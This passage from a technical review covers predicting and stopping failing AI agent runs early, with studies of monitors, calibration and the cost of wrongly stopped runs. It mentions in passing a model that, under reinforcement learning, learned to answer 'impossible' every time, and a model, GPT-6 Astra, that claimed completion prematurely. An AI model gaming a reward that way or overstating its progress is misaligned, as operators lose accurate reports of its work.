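Despite this, stopping a run at the first "impossible" lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The token savings on failed runs ranged from the 28% already mentioned for Opus to the 64% for GPT-5.2, and they varied widely between environments:

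| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Most of the savings and nearly all of the false alarms come from Warehouse, where the researchers set the targets so that half of the runs would miss them. The SWE-bench row is more relevant to coding agents. On SWE-bench, the five models raised no false alarms but stopped only 44 of 125 failed runs, a failure capture of 35%.

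The false-alarm figures are shares of checks rather than of runs. GPT-5.2's overall rate of 6.6%, for instance, is 183 alarms in 2,776 checks. The share of successful runs that the rule ends can be higher, because a single alarm is enough to end a run. The Warehouse figures may be too low, since the denominator of about 1,280 checks per model seems to include the runs that were bound to fail.

An operator should expect smaller savings than these, for two reasons. The savings leave out the tokens spent on asking the questions. The design also counted a run as a failure if it solved its task after exceeding the budget, so some of the alarms counted as correct were for runs that were slow but eventually succeeded.

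Training improved the yes-or-no judgement of feasibility much more than the cost estimate. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on a simpler version of Sokoban. On a test where half of the positions were feasible, the model judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of cases before training and in about 90% after training on examples with correct answers.

Predicting a range for the remaining cost was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true value 10.5% of the time. Training on examples followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, raised this to 47%. Training on examples with very wide ranges raised it above 90%, but such ranges are of little use for planning. Reinforcement learning alone failed, and in two attempts the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

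The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another. On SWE-bench, the trained model gave an answer in the required format only about half the time and judged feasibility correctly in 29% of cases.

### Letting the agent quit

An operator can also let the model decide when to stop. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, compared two ways of doing this. In one, they added an instruction telling the agent it could end the run if it saw no further chance of progress. In the other, they made a separate call to the same model after every step, showed it the history and asked whether to stop. They tested four open models with a limit of 40 steps per task.

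The table shows results for ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, with the average number of steps in brackets. "Progress lost" is the average share of a task's subgoals, in percentage points, that the agent reached in a normal run but not in the run with early exit.

| Model | Normal run | Agent may quit | Progress lost | Separate check | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% (33) | 14.2% (16) | 14.1 | 20.9% (10) | 16.3 |
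| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% (19) | 61.2% (14) | 17.4 | 70.2% (13) | 8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% (35) | 14.9% (24) | 15.9 | 11.2% (25) | 16.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% (26) | 31.3% (17) | 26.0 | 57.5% (21) | 10.8 |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which is fair for Mistral 24B with a separate check. But giving the same model permission to quit nearly halved its success rate. The separate check did better for three of the four models here, but in BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks on a grid, it cut Llama 8B's success rate from 41% to 16% by ending runs after fewer than 7 steps on average. The researchers also varied the wording of the instructions, choosing a stricter or more lenient version for each model.

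They also tried ending a run only if the separate check recommended stopping and the agent then agreed. On ALFWorld this kept most of the successes, but for three of the models it saved no more than about two steps per task. The exception was Llama 8B, whose runs were half as long and whose success rate fell only from 23.1% to 21.6%.

"Progress lost" is itself somewhat noisy. It ignores tasks on which the early-exit run got further, so ordinary variation between two attempts counts as a loss. With both conditions applied, Llama 70B completed more tasks than in normal runs (80.6% against 76.1%) but still lost 5.8 points of progress by this measure.

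All four models are small or old by current standards, and the *BAGEN* models are no longer the latest. Newer models may estimate their chances of success more accurately, but GPT-6 Astra's premature claims of completion suggest that overconfidence has not disappeared.

### What noise does to a simple rule

The most common stopping rule, called patience, ends a run when *k* checks in a row bring no new best score. Five invented runs illustrate how it behaves. In each, a coding agent has to make 20 visible tests pass. If allowed to continue, the first four would eventually succeed and the last would fail.

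| What is happening | Tests passed at checks 1 to 10 | *k* = 3 stops at check | *k* = 5 stops at check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, unreliable tests | 4, 7, 5, 6, 7, 10, 9, 12, 13, 13 | 5 | – |
| Setback, then repair | 6, 8, 9, 3, 5, 7, 12, 15, 18, 20 | 6 | – |
| Long search, then solution | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 14, 18, 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Work the tests don't cover | 12, 17, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 6 | 8 |
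| No progress, unreliable tests | 5, 6, 5, 7, 6, 5, 8, 6, 5, 6 | 10 | – |

With *k* = 3, the rule ends all four good runs before it ends the bad one.

In the top row, the agent really gets one more test working at each check, but some tests pass or fail at random. A chance reading of 7 at the second check sets a record that the agent doesn't beat until the sixth. The same randomness keeps the stalled run in the bottom row from being stopped, because every lucky reading sets a new record and restarts the count.

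The agent in the second row rewrites a module and breaks six tests before repairing them. A rule that compared each reading with the previous one, instead of with the best so far, would count the recovery from 3 to 5 to 7 as progress and let the run continue. But it would never end the stalled run, because that run's readings keep bouncing up and down.

The agent is still reading code during the long search, and a patience of fewer than seven checks would stop the run too early. The operator has to learn that number from past runs.

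In the fourth row, the measure has saturated. All 20 visible tests pass from the third check onwards, so the measure cannot show any further progress as the agent handles cases that only the verifier covers.

### Smoothing and repeated alarms

Averaging the last few readings reduces random scatter. If the errors are independent, the average of three readings scatters about 42% less than a single reading. But the average lags behind the agent's current state. When progress is steady, the three-reading average estimates how far the agent had got one check ago.

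In the top row of the table, the three-reading averages are 5.3, 6.0, 6.0, 7.7, 8.7 and then keep rising, so a patience of three no longer ends the run. In the bottom row, they stay between 5.3 and 6.3. The operator can now require a new best to beat the old one by at least half a test. With that requirement, the rule ends the stalled run at check 7 instead of check 10.

Smoothing does not prevent the error in the other three runs. The run with the setback still ends at check 6, and the flat and saturated runs each end two checks later.

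Another remedy is to stop only after several alarms in a row. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm at 10% of the checks in a good run and a correct alarm at 70% of the checks in a doomed run, each time independently:

| Alarms in a row needed to stop | Good runs stopped within 20 checks | Average checks before a doomed run stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 6.4 |

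If one alarm were enough to stop a run, a monitor that is right on 90% of its checks of good runs would stop nearly all of them. Requiring three alarms prevents almost all of these mistaken stops, but it lets each doomed run continue for five more checks.

Waiting for a third alarm before stopping the agent usually helps less than it would if alarms were independent, which they rarely are. A flat stretch triggers an alarm at every check for the same reason, so waiting for the third only delays the false stop by two checks.

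Requiring two small changes in a row before stopping works best against noise that comes and goes. In Shrivastava's experiment, the distances between drafts shrank on average, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of the runs. The requirement keeps one minor revision from ending the loop before a major one.

### How progress unfolds over many hours

The right remedy depends on which kind of noise is common, and in long runs that seems to be the flat stretch. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) collected progress curves from 13 public sources of agent runs, many of them 12 hours long, and describes the typical curve as a staircase with long flat stretches and rare jumps. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) found that many runs in machine-learning competitions reached their best score late.

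The three-hour runs that Li and colleagues studied fit this pattern. The median successful run took 57 minutes, but 42% of the solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Lasting setbacks were less common. Only 65 runs finished clearly below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can destroy earlier work.

An agent may not get out of a flat stretch on its own. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was improving the design of a neural network. It made rapid gains early, then small gains in most of the next seven experiments, and almost none in the 29 after that. It kept proposing plausible variations and did not detect that it had exhausted this kind of change. In the detective-style games of *MemGround* (2026), models typically made no progress for long periods until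 the software gave them a hint.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, measured how informative a flat stretch is. They used 665 runs of up to 12 hours from AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks, and 724 runs of up to 20 hours from the software benchmark FrontierSWE. Both benchmarks grade intermediate submissions, on a scale the researchers give as 0 to 100. They compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in time, to hold task difficulty and model ability constant.

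The longer an agent had gone without improving, the less likely it was to improve in the next step. On FrontierSWE, each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best in the next step by 0.74. On AutoLab the factor was 0.92, too close to 1 to rule out chance.

But the size of the next improvement depended on *headroom*, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the same task, and a dry spell did not predict it. When a run was 10 points behind the other runs, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. A patience rule would have treated two runs of the same model on the same task alike, because both had gone about a tenth of the time limit without improving, but the one at 65 points later gained 22.7 and the one at 91 gained 1.0.

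Zheng and colleagues then replayed stopping rules on the recorded runs. One rule predicted further gain from other models' runs at the same headroom and elapsed time, and ended the run when the predicted gain was too small. With an average of half the time limit per task, it scored 5.9 points above the best simple alternatives on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. When they replaced headroom with the time since the last improvement, the advantage shrank to 2.6 and 1.2 points.

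This is good evidence against relying on patience alone, but it applies to tasks where every improvement counts and the best submission so far cannot be lost. Measuring headroom also requires scores from other runs on the same task, which an operator with a new problem doesn't have. Little published evidence covers runs that last for days, or everyday work that is judged only at the end.

### Early measures and final results

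Medical researchers have long used early measures, called *surrogate endpoints*, in place of later results. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome that matters.

*Improving interim decisions in randomized trials by exploiting information on short-term outcomes* (Van Lancker, Vandebosch and Vansteelandt, 2019) uses the example of a trial of a new drug for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. The trial's main outcome is whether laboratory cultures show a patient to be free of the bacteria 60 weeks after joining. At an interim analysis, many patients have a result from week 16 but not yet from week 60.

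The method first uses the patients who have both results to estimate how well the week-16 result, together with facts such as age, predicts the week-60 result. It then predicts the missing week-60 results and calculates conditional power from the observed and predicted results together. The weight given to the early results therefore depends on how well they predict the later ones in the same trial, and they add nothing if they have no predictive value.

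In simulations based on data from an earlier trial of the drug, the week-16 result alone explained about 39% of the variation in the final outcome when the drug had no effect. Adding the week-16 result to an interim analysis raised the chance of stopping the trial from 56% to 64% when the drug did not work. It also raised the chance of stopping when the drug did work, from 1.8% to 3.0%, because the futility boundary becomes stricter as information accumulates.

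The timing of the early measurement also matters. With the week-16 result, the trial had half of its planned information after recruiting 72% of its patients, compared with 77% without it. When the early measurement came at 12 months, the figure was 75%, because fewer patients had reached that point.

The same calculation works for agents, with finished runs in place of patients who have both results. Suppose 60 of 100 past runs succeeded, and that at the fourth check 30 of the successes and 24 of the failures had passed no tests. A run with no tests passed at that check then has a 30 in 54 chance of success, or 56%, which is only slightly below the 60% average. The test count is accurate, but it gives almost no reason to stop the run. If only 3 successes and 20 failures still had no tests passed at the twelfth check, the chance of success for such a run is 13%, so a count of zero is then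 strong evidence that the run will fail.

Relying on the surrogate alone is riskier. In *Group Sequential Testing of a Treatment Effect Using a Surrogate Marker*, Parast and Bartroff (2024) consider trials that never measure the final outcome and instead use an earlier study to estimate how the surrogate relates to it. They warn that with a poor surrogate, the obvious approach can indicate a benefit where none exists. Their method uses only the relation among untreated patients, which under their assumptions keeps the estimate from exceeding the true effect.

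It still requires that relation to be the same in both studies. An operator makes a similar assumption by keeping the same stopping rule after switching to a new model. If the new model reads more code before its first edit, a zero at the twelfth check may no longer be much evidence that the agent is stuck.

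## Predicting from a partial run that it will fail

Each progress signal is weak evidence on its own. An operator with enough finished runs can train a monitor to combine many signals into a *failure score*, which the monitor computes at each check and which rises with the chance of failure.

### Learning from finished runs

The training data are finished runs whose outcomes the verifier has determined. The operator takes every *prefix* of each run (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) and labels it with the run's final outcome. A run that failed after 40 steps therefore yields 40 examples of failure, including some from before anything had gone wrong.

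These early examples are still useful. Suppose ten training runs begin the same way and seven of them fail. Training usually penalises a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, and the total penalty for these ten runs is smallest when the predicted chance of failure is 0.7. The monitor therefore learns how often runs that begin this way fail. Real runs rarely begin identically, so it has to generalise from similar ones.

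Long runs yield more prefixes than short ones and could dominate the training. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, prevent this by giving each prefix of a run with *T* steps a weight of 1/(*T* + 1), so that every run counts equally. They also keep all prefixes of a run together when they split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise the monitor could train on the first 20 steps of a run and then be tested on the first 21.

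*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes differently, by whether the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, such as three. Early prefixes of a failing run therefore count as safe. Using a larger number of steps gave earlier warnings, but on two of the four benchmarks it could also lower the share of failing runs that the monitor caught. A three-step warning saves little money, because almost all of the run's cost has been paid by then.

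### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually report a monitor's *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which measures how well it ranks runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A monitor is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the runs with a score of 0.7 go on to fail. A monitor can rank runs well and still give badly wrong probabilities, as six invented runs show:

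| Run | Outcome | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| B | Succeeded | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| C | Failed | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| D | Succeeded | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| E | Succeeded | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| F | Succeeded | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Pairing each of the two failing runs with each of the four successful runs gives eight pairs. The failing run has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. But the raw scores average 0.80 although only a third of the runs failed, and a rule that stops runs above 0.5 would end all six. Dividing each run's odds of failure by 11, as in the last column, leaves the order and the AUC unchanged but lowers the average to 0.33, and the same rule then ends only run A.

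*Platt scaling* is a common correction of this kind. It multiplies the logarithm of the predicted odds by one number and adds another. The operator fits both numbers to finished runs that were not used in training. Platt scaling corrects the probabilities but can't improve a poor ranking of the runs.

Even a predictor with a good AUC may miss most failing runs if it must rarely stop successful ones. Suppose the scores of failing and successful runs follow two bell curves of equal width. If a single check may stop 5% of the successful runs, it catches about 14% of failing runs with an AUC of 0.65 and about 43% with an AUC of 0.85.

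### Token probabilities and other cheap signals

Pham and colleagues designed their monitor, AgentStop, for agents that run on a laptop, where the monitor must use very little energy. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and low values suggest uncertainty. AgentStop uses the ten lowest probabilities at each step, the number of tokens written and the overlap with the previous step. It feeds them to *boosted decision trees*, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The monitor makes one decision per run, after a step the operator chooses in advance.

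With Qwen3 models of 30 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7 in the first few steps. Thresholds that kept the false-stop rate below 5% gave these savings:

| Test | Success rate without stopping | Decision after step | Reduction in wasted energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 86% | 3 or 4 | 25% |
| FRAMES (questions needing several documents) | 62% | 5 | over 20% |
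| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 19% | 5 | 18–19% |

These are shares of the energy that failed runs would have used, so the savings are a smaller share of the energy used by all runs. On SWE-bench, more than four in five runs failed, which makes it easy to be right when stopping one. No run succeeded there after step 60, and Pham and colleagues left out all energy used beyond that point, so the monitor's reported savings exclude those that a simple cap would also have achieved.

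The same method was no better than chance on question answering with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, whose token probabilities were similar in successful and failed runs. Many providers also don't reveal token probabilities for their closed models. The probes of internal activations that Ruan and colleagues used also require access to the model itself.

Failure may be harder to predict in longer searches. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on research questions that often took dozens of searches and page visits. The researchers recorded token probabilities and asked the agent for its confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUC above 0.60. At 90% of the run, all were below 0.70, and the agent's stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.85 only at the final step. Combining the signals in boosted trees did not help.

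The study attributes this partly to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the agent abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 times per run. Low confidence in a line of search that the agent is about to drop is poor evidence about the final answer. The pattern also held within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. But these signals measure only uncertainty, and the study did not test a monitor trained to read what the agent was doing.

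### Reading the run itself

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tests such a monitor, FailFast, on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task description and the last eight steps, including the agent's thoughts, commands and results. It also reads the most recent step that changed the code, even if it is older. Because FailFast reads only text, it can monitor agents whose models are closed.

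The researchers ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B 11 times on each of 500 bugs. They used 350 bugs for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, so the monitor never trained on a test bug. A run can have up to 100 steps, but its final outcome gives only one label for all of them, so they added two training goals that were more detailed.

In the first, the monitor had to estimate the share of broken tests that the half-finished repair passed when replayed. For the second, the researchers paired a successful and a failed run on the same bug, at roughly the same stage, and trained the monitor to identify the successful one. Both runs have the same task description, so the monitor has to use differences in the agent's behaviour.

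During a run, a simple formula combines the monitor's predictions with the number of steps taken. Checks begin after step 20, and the rule ends a run only after a set number of alarms. The comparison used 500 test runs of the Qwen3.6-27B agent, of which 333 would have succeeded and 167 would have failed. The target false-stop rate was 5%.

| Method | Failing runs caught | Good runs stopped | Tokens saved |
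|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 51 (30.5%) | 16 | 20.4% |
| AgentStop, adapted to check at every step | 35 (21.0%) | 16 | 12.5% |
| Step count alone | 33 (19.8%) | 16 | 11.4% |

FailFast stopped 13.4% of the runs but saved 20.4% of the tokens, because the runs it stopped used unusually many tokens. Using step count alone achieved more than half of that saving. Adding AgentStop's token probabilities increased the saving very little in this test, although Pham and colleagues built AgentStop for a different agent with different software.

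If the operator accepts a false-stop rate of 25%, FailFast catches 68% of failing runs and saves 49% of the tokens. Some of that saving comes from stopping runs that would have succeeded.

A larger monitor did no better. The monitor with 4 billion parameters caught 25.7% of failing runs at the 5% target, while the one with 0.6 billion caught 30.5%. The difference is only eight runs, so the larger monitor may not be worse. Training on more runs seemed to help more than increasing the monitor's size. Using 11 runs per bug instead of six raised the share of failures caught from 29.3% to 30.5% at the 5% target, and from 48.5% to 58.1% at a 15% target.

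Training a monitor matters more than its size. Huang and colleagues asked a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge partial runs without training it on the task. It required a model call at every step, but it ranked runs no better than a simple statistical detector of unusual activity and far worse than their small trained monitor.

The number of failures caught can also be misleading if the alarms come late. With an agent based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, FailFast, AgentStop and step count each caught about 35% of failing runs. FailFast saved 15.7% of the tokens, but the other two saved only 10% to 11% because their alarms came later. In the *PrefixGuard* tests, two older methods caught at least 81% of failing runs on three benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended.

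### Ending benchmark runs early

Shi and colleagues use early prediction to make benchmarks cheaper. In June 2026, testing a leading model once on SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and developers repeat such tests after every change to an agent. Their method, EarlyEval, ends a run as soon as the outcome seems clear and records the predicted outcome as the result. It can also stop runs that seem likely to succeed, because a wrong prediction distorts a score but doesn't lose anyone's work.

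It uses two sets of boosted trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. If neither prediction is confident enough, the run continues. The trees receive several hundred features, including how often the agent has searched, edited and tested, which errors have appeared, and what the task and the agent's commands contain. On SWE-bench they also receive information about the correct repair.

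On SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence threshold of 0.95, the two predictors together stopped 35% of runs and correctly judged 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens. The measured success rates of the 16 agents shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average. Only three agents changed rank, by one place each, and the rank correlation was 0.991, where 1 means the same order. Across all the tests, the rank correlation was at least 0.959.

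Only the failure predictor matters to an operator who wants to stop futile runs. In each test, Shi and colleagues trained the predictor without any runs of the agent being tested. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, and Toolathlon contains tasks that require many different tools.

| Test and threshold | Runs stopped as failures | Share that really failed | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 0.95 | 14.4% | 96.7% | 15.4% |
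| Toolathlon, 0.90 | 27.6% | 96.6% | 23.0% |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model, 0.90 | 19.3% | 89.4% | 24.6% |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar agent software, 0.85 | 11.2% | 91.8% | 12.7% |

Success was harder to predict than failure. In the last of these tests, only 69% of the runs that the success predictor stopped would have succeeded, and on Toolathlon its confidence was never high enough to stop a run.

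The result in the first row is unusually good. If 60 of 100 runs would succeed, the predictor stops about 14 of the 40 failing runs and an average of 0.5 successful ones, which is a failure capture of 35% at a false-stop rate below 1%. FailFast caught fewer failures on the same benchmark at five times the false-stop rate. EarlyEval may have done better partly because its training data included other agents' attempts at the same tasks on which Shi and colleagues tested it.

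### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't detect that a run is going wrong. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones. A monitor that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones has an AUC of 0.85 across all 200 runs. But among runs of equal difficulty its AUC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score.

Step count can mislead in the same way. Suppose successful runs take 20 steps on easy tasks and failed runs take 18, while on hard tasks successful runs take 60 steps and failed runs take 55. Failed runs are shorter on both easy and hard tasks. But over all 200 runs, failed runs average 51 steps and successful runs average 27, because most failures are on hard tasks.

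Real coding agents show a similar reversal. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents they studied on SWE-bench Verified. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. They advise against using length alone to detect failure.

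They acknowledge that this comparison also has a weakness, because different agents succeeded and failed on each task, and stronger agents may work for longer. It therefore doesn't show whether a long run by a particular agent on a particular task predicts failure.

Differences between agents can also make a warning sign misleading. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that began editing early solved fewer tasks, and suggested that a monitor could watch for early edits. But each agent kept the same habits on every task. An agent using Claude 3 Opus always started editing at once, while one using Claude 4 Sonnet waited about ten steps. An alarm for early edits would therefore mostly identify weak agents, and would be little help to an operator who has only one agent and wants to know which of its runs to stop.

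The *EarlyEval* results don't rule out that the monitor recognises hard tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved. A monitor with data on other agents' failures at a task can predict another failure almost from the start of a run. Removing the task description from EarlyEval's features made little difference, but file names in the agent's commands and details of the correct repair can also identify the task. When Shi and colleagues removed all the features that describe the agent's behaviour and kept the text and the repair details, the method still stopped 23% of runs with 95% accuracy.

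FailFast was tested on tasks that were new to it, and its results separate the two explanations better. Of the 167 failing runs, step count alone caught 33. A version of FailFast without the recent steps, which relied mainly on the task description, caught 38. A version with the recent steps but no task description caught 44, and the full monitor caught 51. Recent behaviour does help, but adding it to the monitor caught only 13 more runs. The failing runs come from 100 tasks with five attempts each, so they are not independent.

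The cleanest test compares runs by the same agent on the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) collected 50 runs per task from each of three models and kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Its method converts every action and every response from the environment into an embedding, and a small network condenses the run into a single point. It then compares a new run's point with the average for a few successful runs of the same task and the average for a few failed ones. On complete runs, the AUC reached 0.95.

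Partial runs were harder. A version of the method trained on prefixes stopped a run when its predicted chance of either success or failure exceeded a threshold:

| Tasks | Threshold | Runs stopped | Correct predictions | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.9 | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| Calling software functions | 0.9 | 37% | 90% | 16% |

A calibrated predictor would have been right at least 90% of the time at this threshold, so this predictor's probabilities were too high on the customer-service tasks. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings but reduced accuracy to 74% and 77%.

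On a third set of tasks, in which an agent interviews a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis, the predictions were close to chance, partly because the interview did not always determine the outcome. When the researchers kept the interview fixed and had the model repeat only the final diagnosis ten times, 17% to 34% of the interviews led to a substantial mix of right and wrong answers, depending on the model, compared with only 3% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. No monitor could reliably predict from such an interview whether the diagnosis would be right.

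The right response depends on whether the task is too hard for the agent or the run has gone wrong. If the task is too hard, the operator could decline it before spending anything, and a second attempt will probably fail too. If the agent has taken a wrong turn on a task it often solves, a fresh attempt has a good chance of succeeding. A monitor that mostly detects difficulty will also make its false stops mainly on hard tasks, where a success may be worth the most.

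### New agents and new kinds of task

A monitor trained on one model's runs can still work on another model, but it is much less useful there. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* applied the monitor trained on runs of Qwen3.6-27B to three other models, adjusting the calibration and stopping threshold for each model without retraining the monitor. The table shows the tokens saved at a target false-stop rate of 5%.

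| Model under test | Step count alone | Monitor trained on Qwen3.6-27B | Monitor trained on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 15.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 10.0% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.0% | 16.0% | not reported |

The transferred monitor still did better than step count, but for the first two models it saved only about 60% as much as a monitor trained on each model's own runs. The adjustments also require finished runs of the new model. All four agents worked on the same benchmark with the same software around the model.

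Changing the agent software seems to reduce the savings more than changing the model. On TerminalBench, with the threshold fixed at 0.90, EarlyEval's failure predictor saved 24.6% of steps when the model was unfamiliar, but only 5.0% when the agent software was. Its accuracy was 93% with unfamiliar software and 89% with an unfamiliar model, but with unfamiliar software its confidence reached the threshold less often. The software affects the order in which an agent searches, edits and tests, and many of the predictor's features depend on that order.

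Failure is hardest to predict on new kinds of task. Gill and colleagues found that a network trained on two models had an average AUC of 0.835 on a third, not far below the roughly 0.86 for models included in the training. But when they trained the network on one or two benchmarks and tested it on another, it did no better than an untrained network with random weights, and usually worse, because the patterns it had learned from one kind of work were misleading in another. On the function-calling tasks, for example, a network trained on customer service had an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.807 for the untrained one.

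Their method also requires successful and failed runs of the same task. A developer using reinforcement learning has these because training repeats each task many times, but an operator with a new task does not. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which trained monitors on both conversations and agent runs, also warns that a new domain or agent may require retraining. It found that signs of failure tend to appear in only a few steps, often late in the run. A monitor may miss those steps if they look different in a new kind of work.

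## Weighing wrongly stopped runs against wasted compute

A run with a calibrated failure score of 0.9 still has a 10% chance of success. Whether to stop it depends on what a success is worth, what finishing would cost, and what else the operator could do with the money.

### The break-even chance for one run

Let *V* be the value of a success, *p* the run's chance of success and *c* the cost of finishing it. Continuing earns *pV* on average, so the run should continue when *pV* is greater than *c*. If a success is worth $40 and finishing costs $3, the break-even chance is 3/40, or 7.5%, so a run with a 10% chance should continue.

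Money already spent doesn't affect the decision. If finishing a run costs only $1 more, the break-even chance of success is 2.5%, so the run can look less likely to succeed than it did an hour ago and still be worth finishing.

The break-even chance rises if the operator could make a fresh attempt at the same task. Suppose a fresh attempt costs $6 and succeeds half the time, for a net value of 0.5 × $40 − $6 = $14. If the operator can still make that attempt after the current run fails, continuing is better when

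40*p* − 3 + 14(1 − *p*) > 14

which simplifies to 26*p* > 3, or *p* above 11.5%. A success now adds only $26, because a failure still leaves the operator with an attempt worth $14.

If a deadline or budget leaves room for either continuing or a fresh attempt, but not both, continuing has to be worth more than the fresh attempt. That requires 40*p* − 3 > 14, which raises the break-even chance to 42.5%. A run with a 30% chance should therefore continue only if a fresh attempt can follow it. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one.

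When a fresh attempt replaces a stopped run, the new attempt's chance of success can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider a set of runs, half of which would succeed, and a 90% accurate monitor, which flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. The operator replaces each flagged run with one fresh attempt. If fresh attempts never succeed, the overall success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 10% of the time, it stays the same, and if they succeed 80% of the time, it rises by 35 points.

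When a task is scored on a scale and the operator keeps the best of several attempts, continuing a run is worth only the expected improvement over the best result so far. Suppose the best score is 0.8 and the current run is equally likely to end at 0.6 or 0.9. The run's expected score of 0.75 is below 0.8, but continuing still adds 0.05 on average, because half the time it raises the best score by 0.1.

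In *GainCtrl*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small predictor to estimate this gain from the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Their rule ends an attempt when the predicted gain is too small. They replayed it on recorded runs in simulated shopping, science and household tasks, where it generally reached the same quality with fewer tokens than an adapted version of FailFast. Counting the best result from earlier attempts as well as the current one generally helped. It made no difference on the household tasks, where an attempt either succeeds completely or scores zero.

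### Being able to stop later

These break-even chances apply when the operator must either stop now or commit to the whole remainder of the run. If the operator can check again later and stop then, continuing is worth slightly more.

Suppose a success is again worth $40 and finishing costs $3, but the run has a 7% chance of success, just below break-even. Running it to the end would lose 20 cents on average. However, the next $1 of work includes a test that has a one in five chance of raising the run's chance of success to 30%, and otherwise lowers it to 1.25%. If the chance falls, the operator stops. If it rises, the operator spends another $2 for a 30% chance of $40, which is worth $10 on average after subtracting the $2. Continuing to the next check is therefore worth 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1 on average.

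The average chance after the test is still 7%, so the operator doesn't expect good news. The benefit comes from being able to act on either result, which Shaikh compares to the value of a stock option. This benefit depends on how much the next check can reveal. Most monitors change their estimates far less than this test does, so the true break-even chance is usually only a little below 7.5%.

### Cost per retained success

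An operator with thousands of runs needs to know whether a rule pays overall. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, compare the compute cost per success with and without the rule. Let *g* be the share of the original compute bill that the rule saves, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same bill, and *r* the false-stop rate. The bill becomes 1 − *g* + *m* times its old size and the number of successes becomes 1 − *r* times its old size, so

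relative cost per retained success = (1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

The rule lowers the cost per success when *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. Suppose it saves 20% of compute (*g*) at a false-stop rate of 5% (*r*). If monitoring costs 2% of the bill (*m*), the cost per success is 0.82/0.95 = 0.86 times the cost without the rule, or about 14% lower. If monitoring costs 20%, the cost per success is 1.00/0.95 = 1.05 times the cost without the rule, or about 5% higher.

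This formula values a lost success only at its average compute cost. Suppose 100 runs cost $300 and 60 of them succeed, so each success costs $5. With the cheaper monitor, the rule saves $60, costs $6 to operate and loses three successes, which lowers the cost per success to $4.32. But if each success is worth $40, the operator loses $120 in successes to save a net $54.

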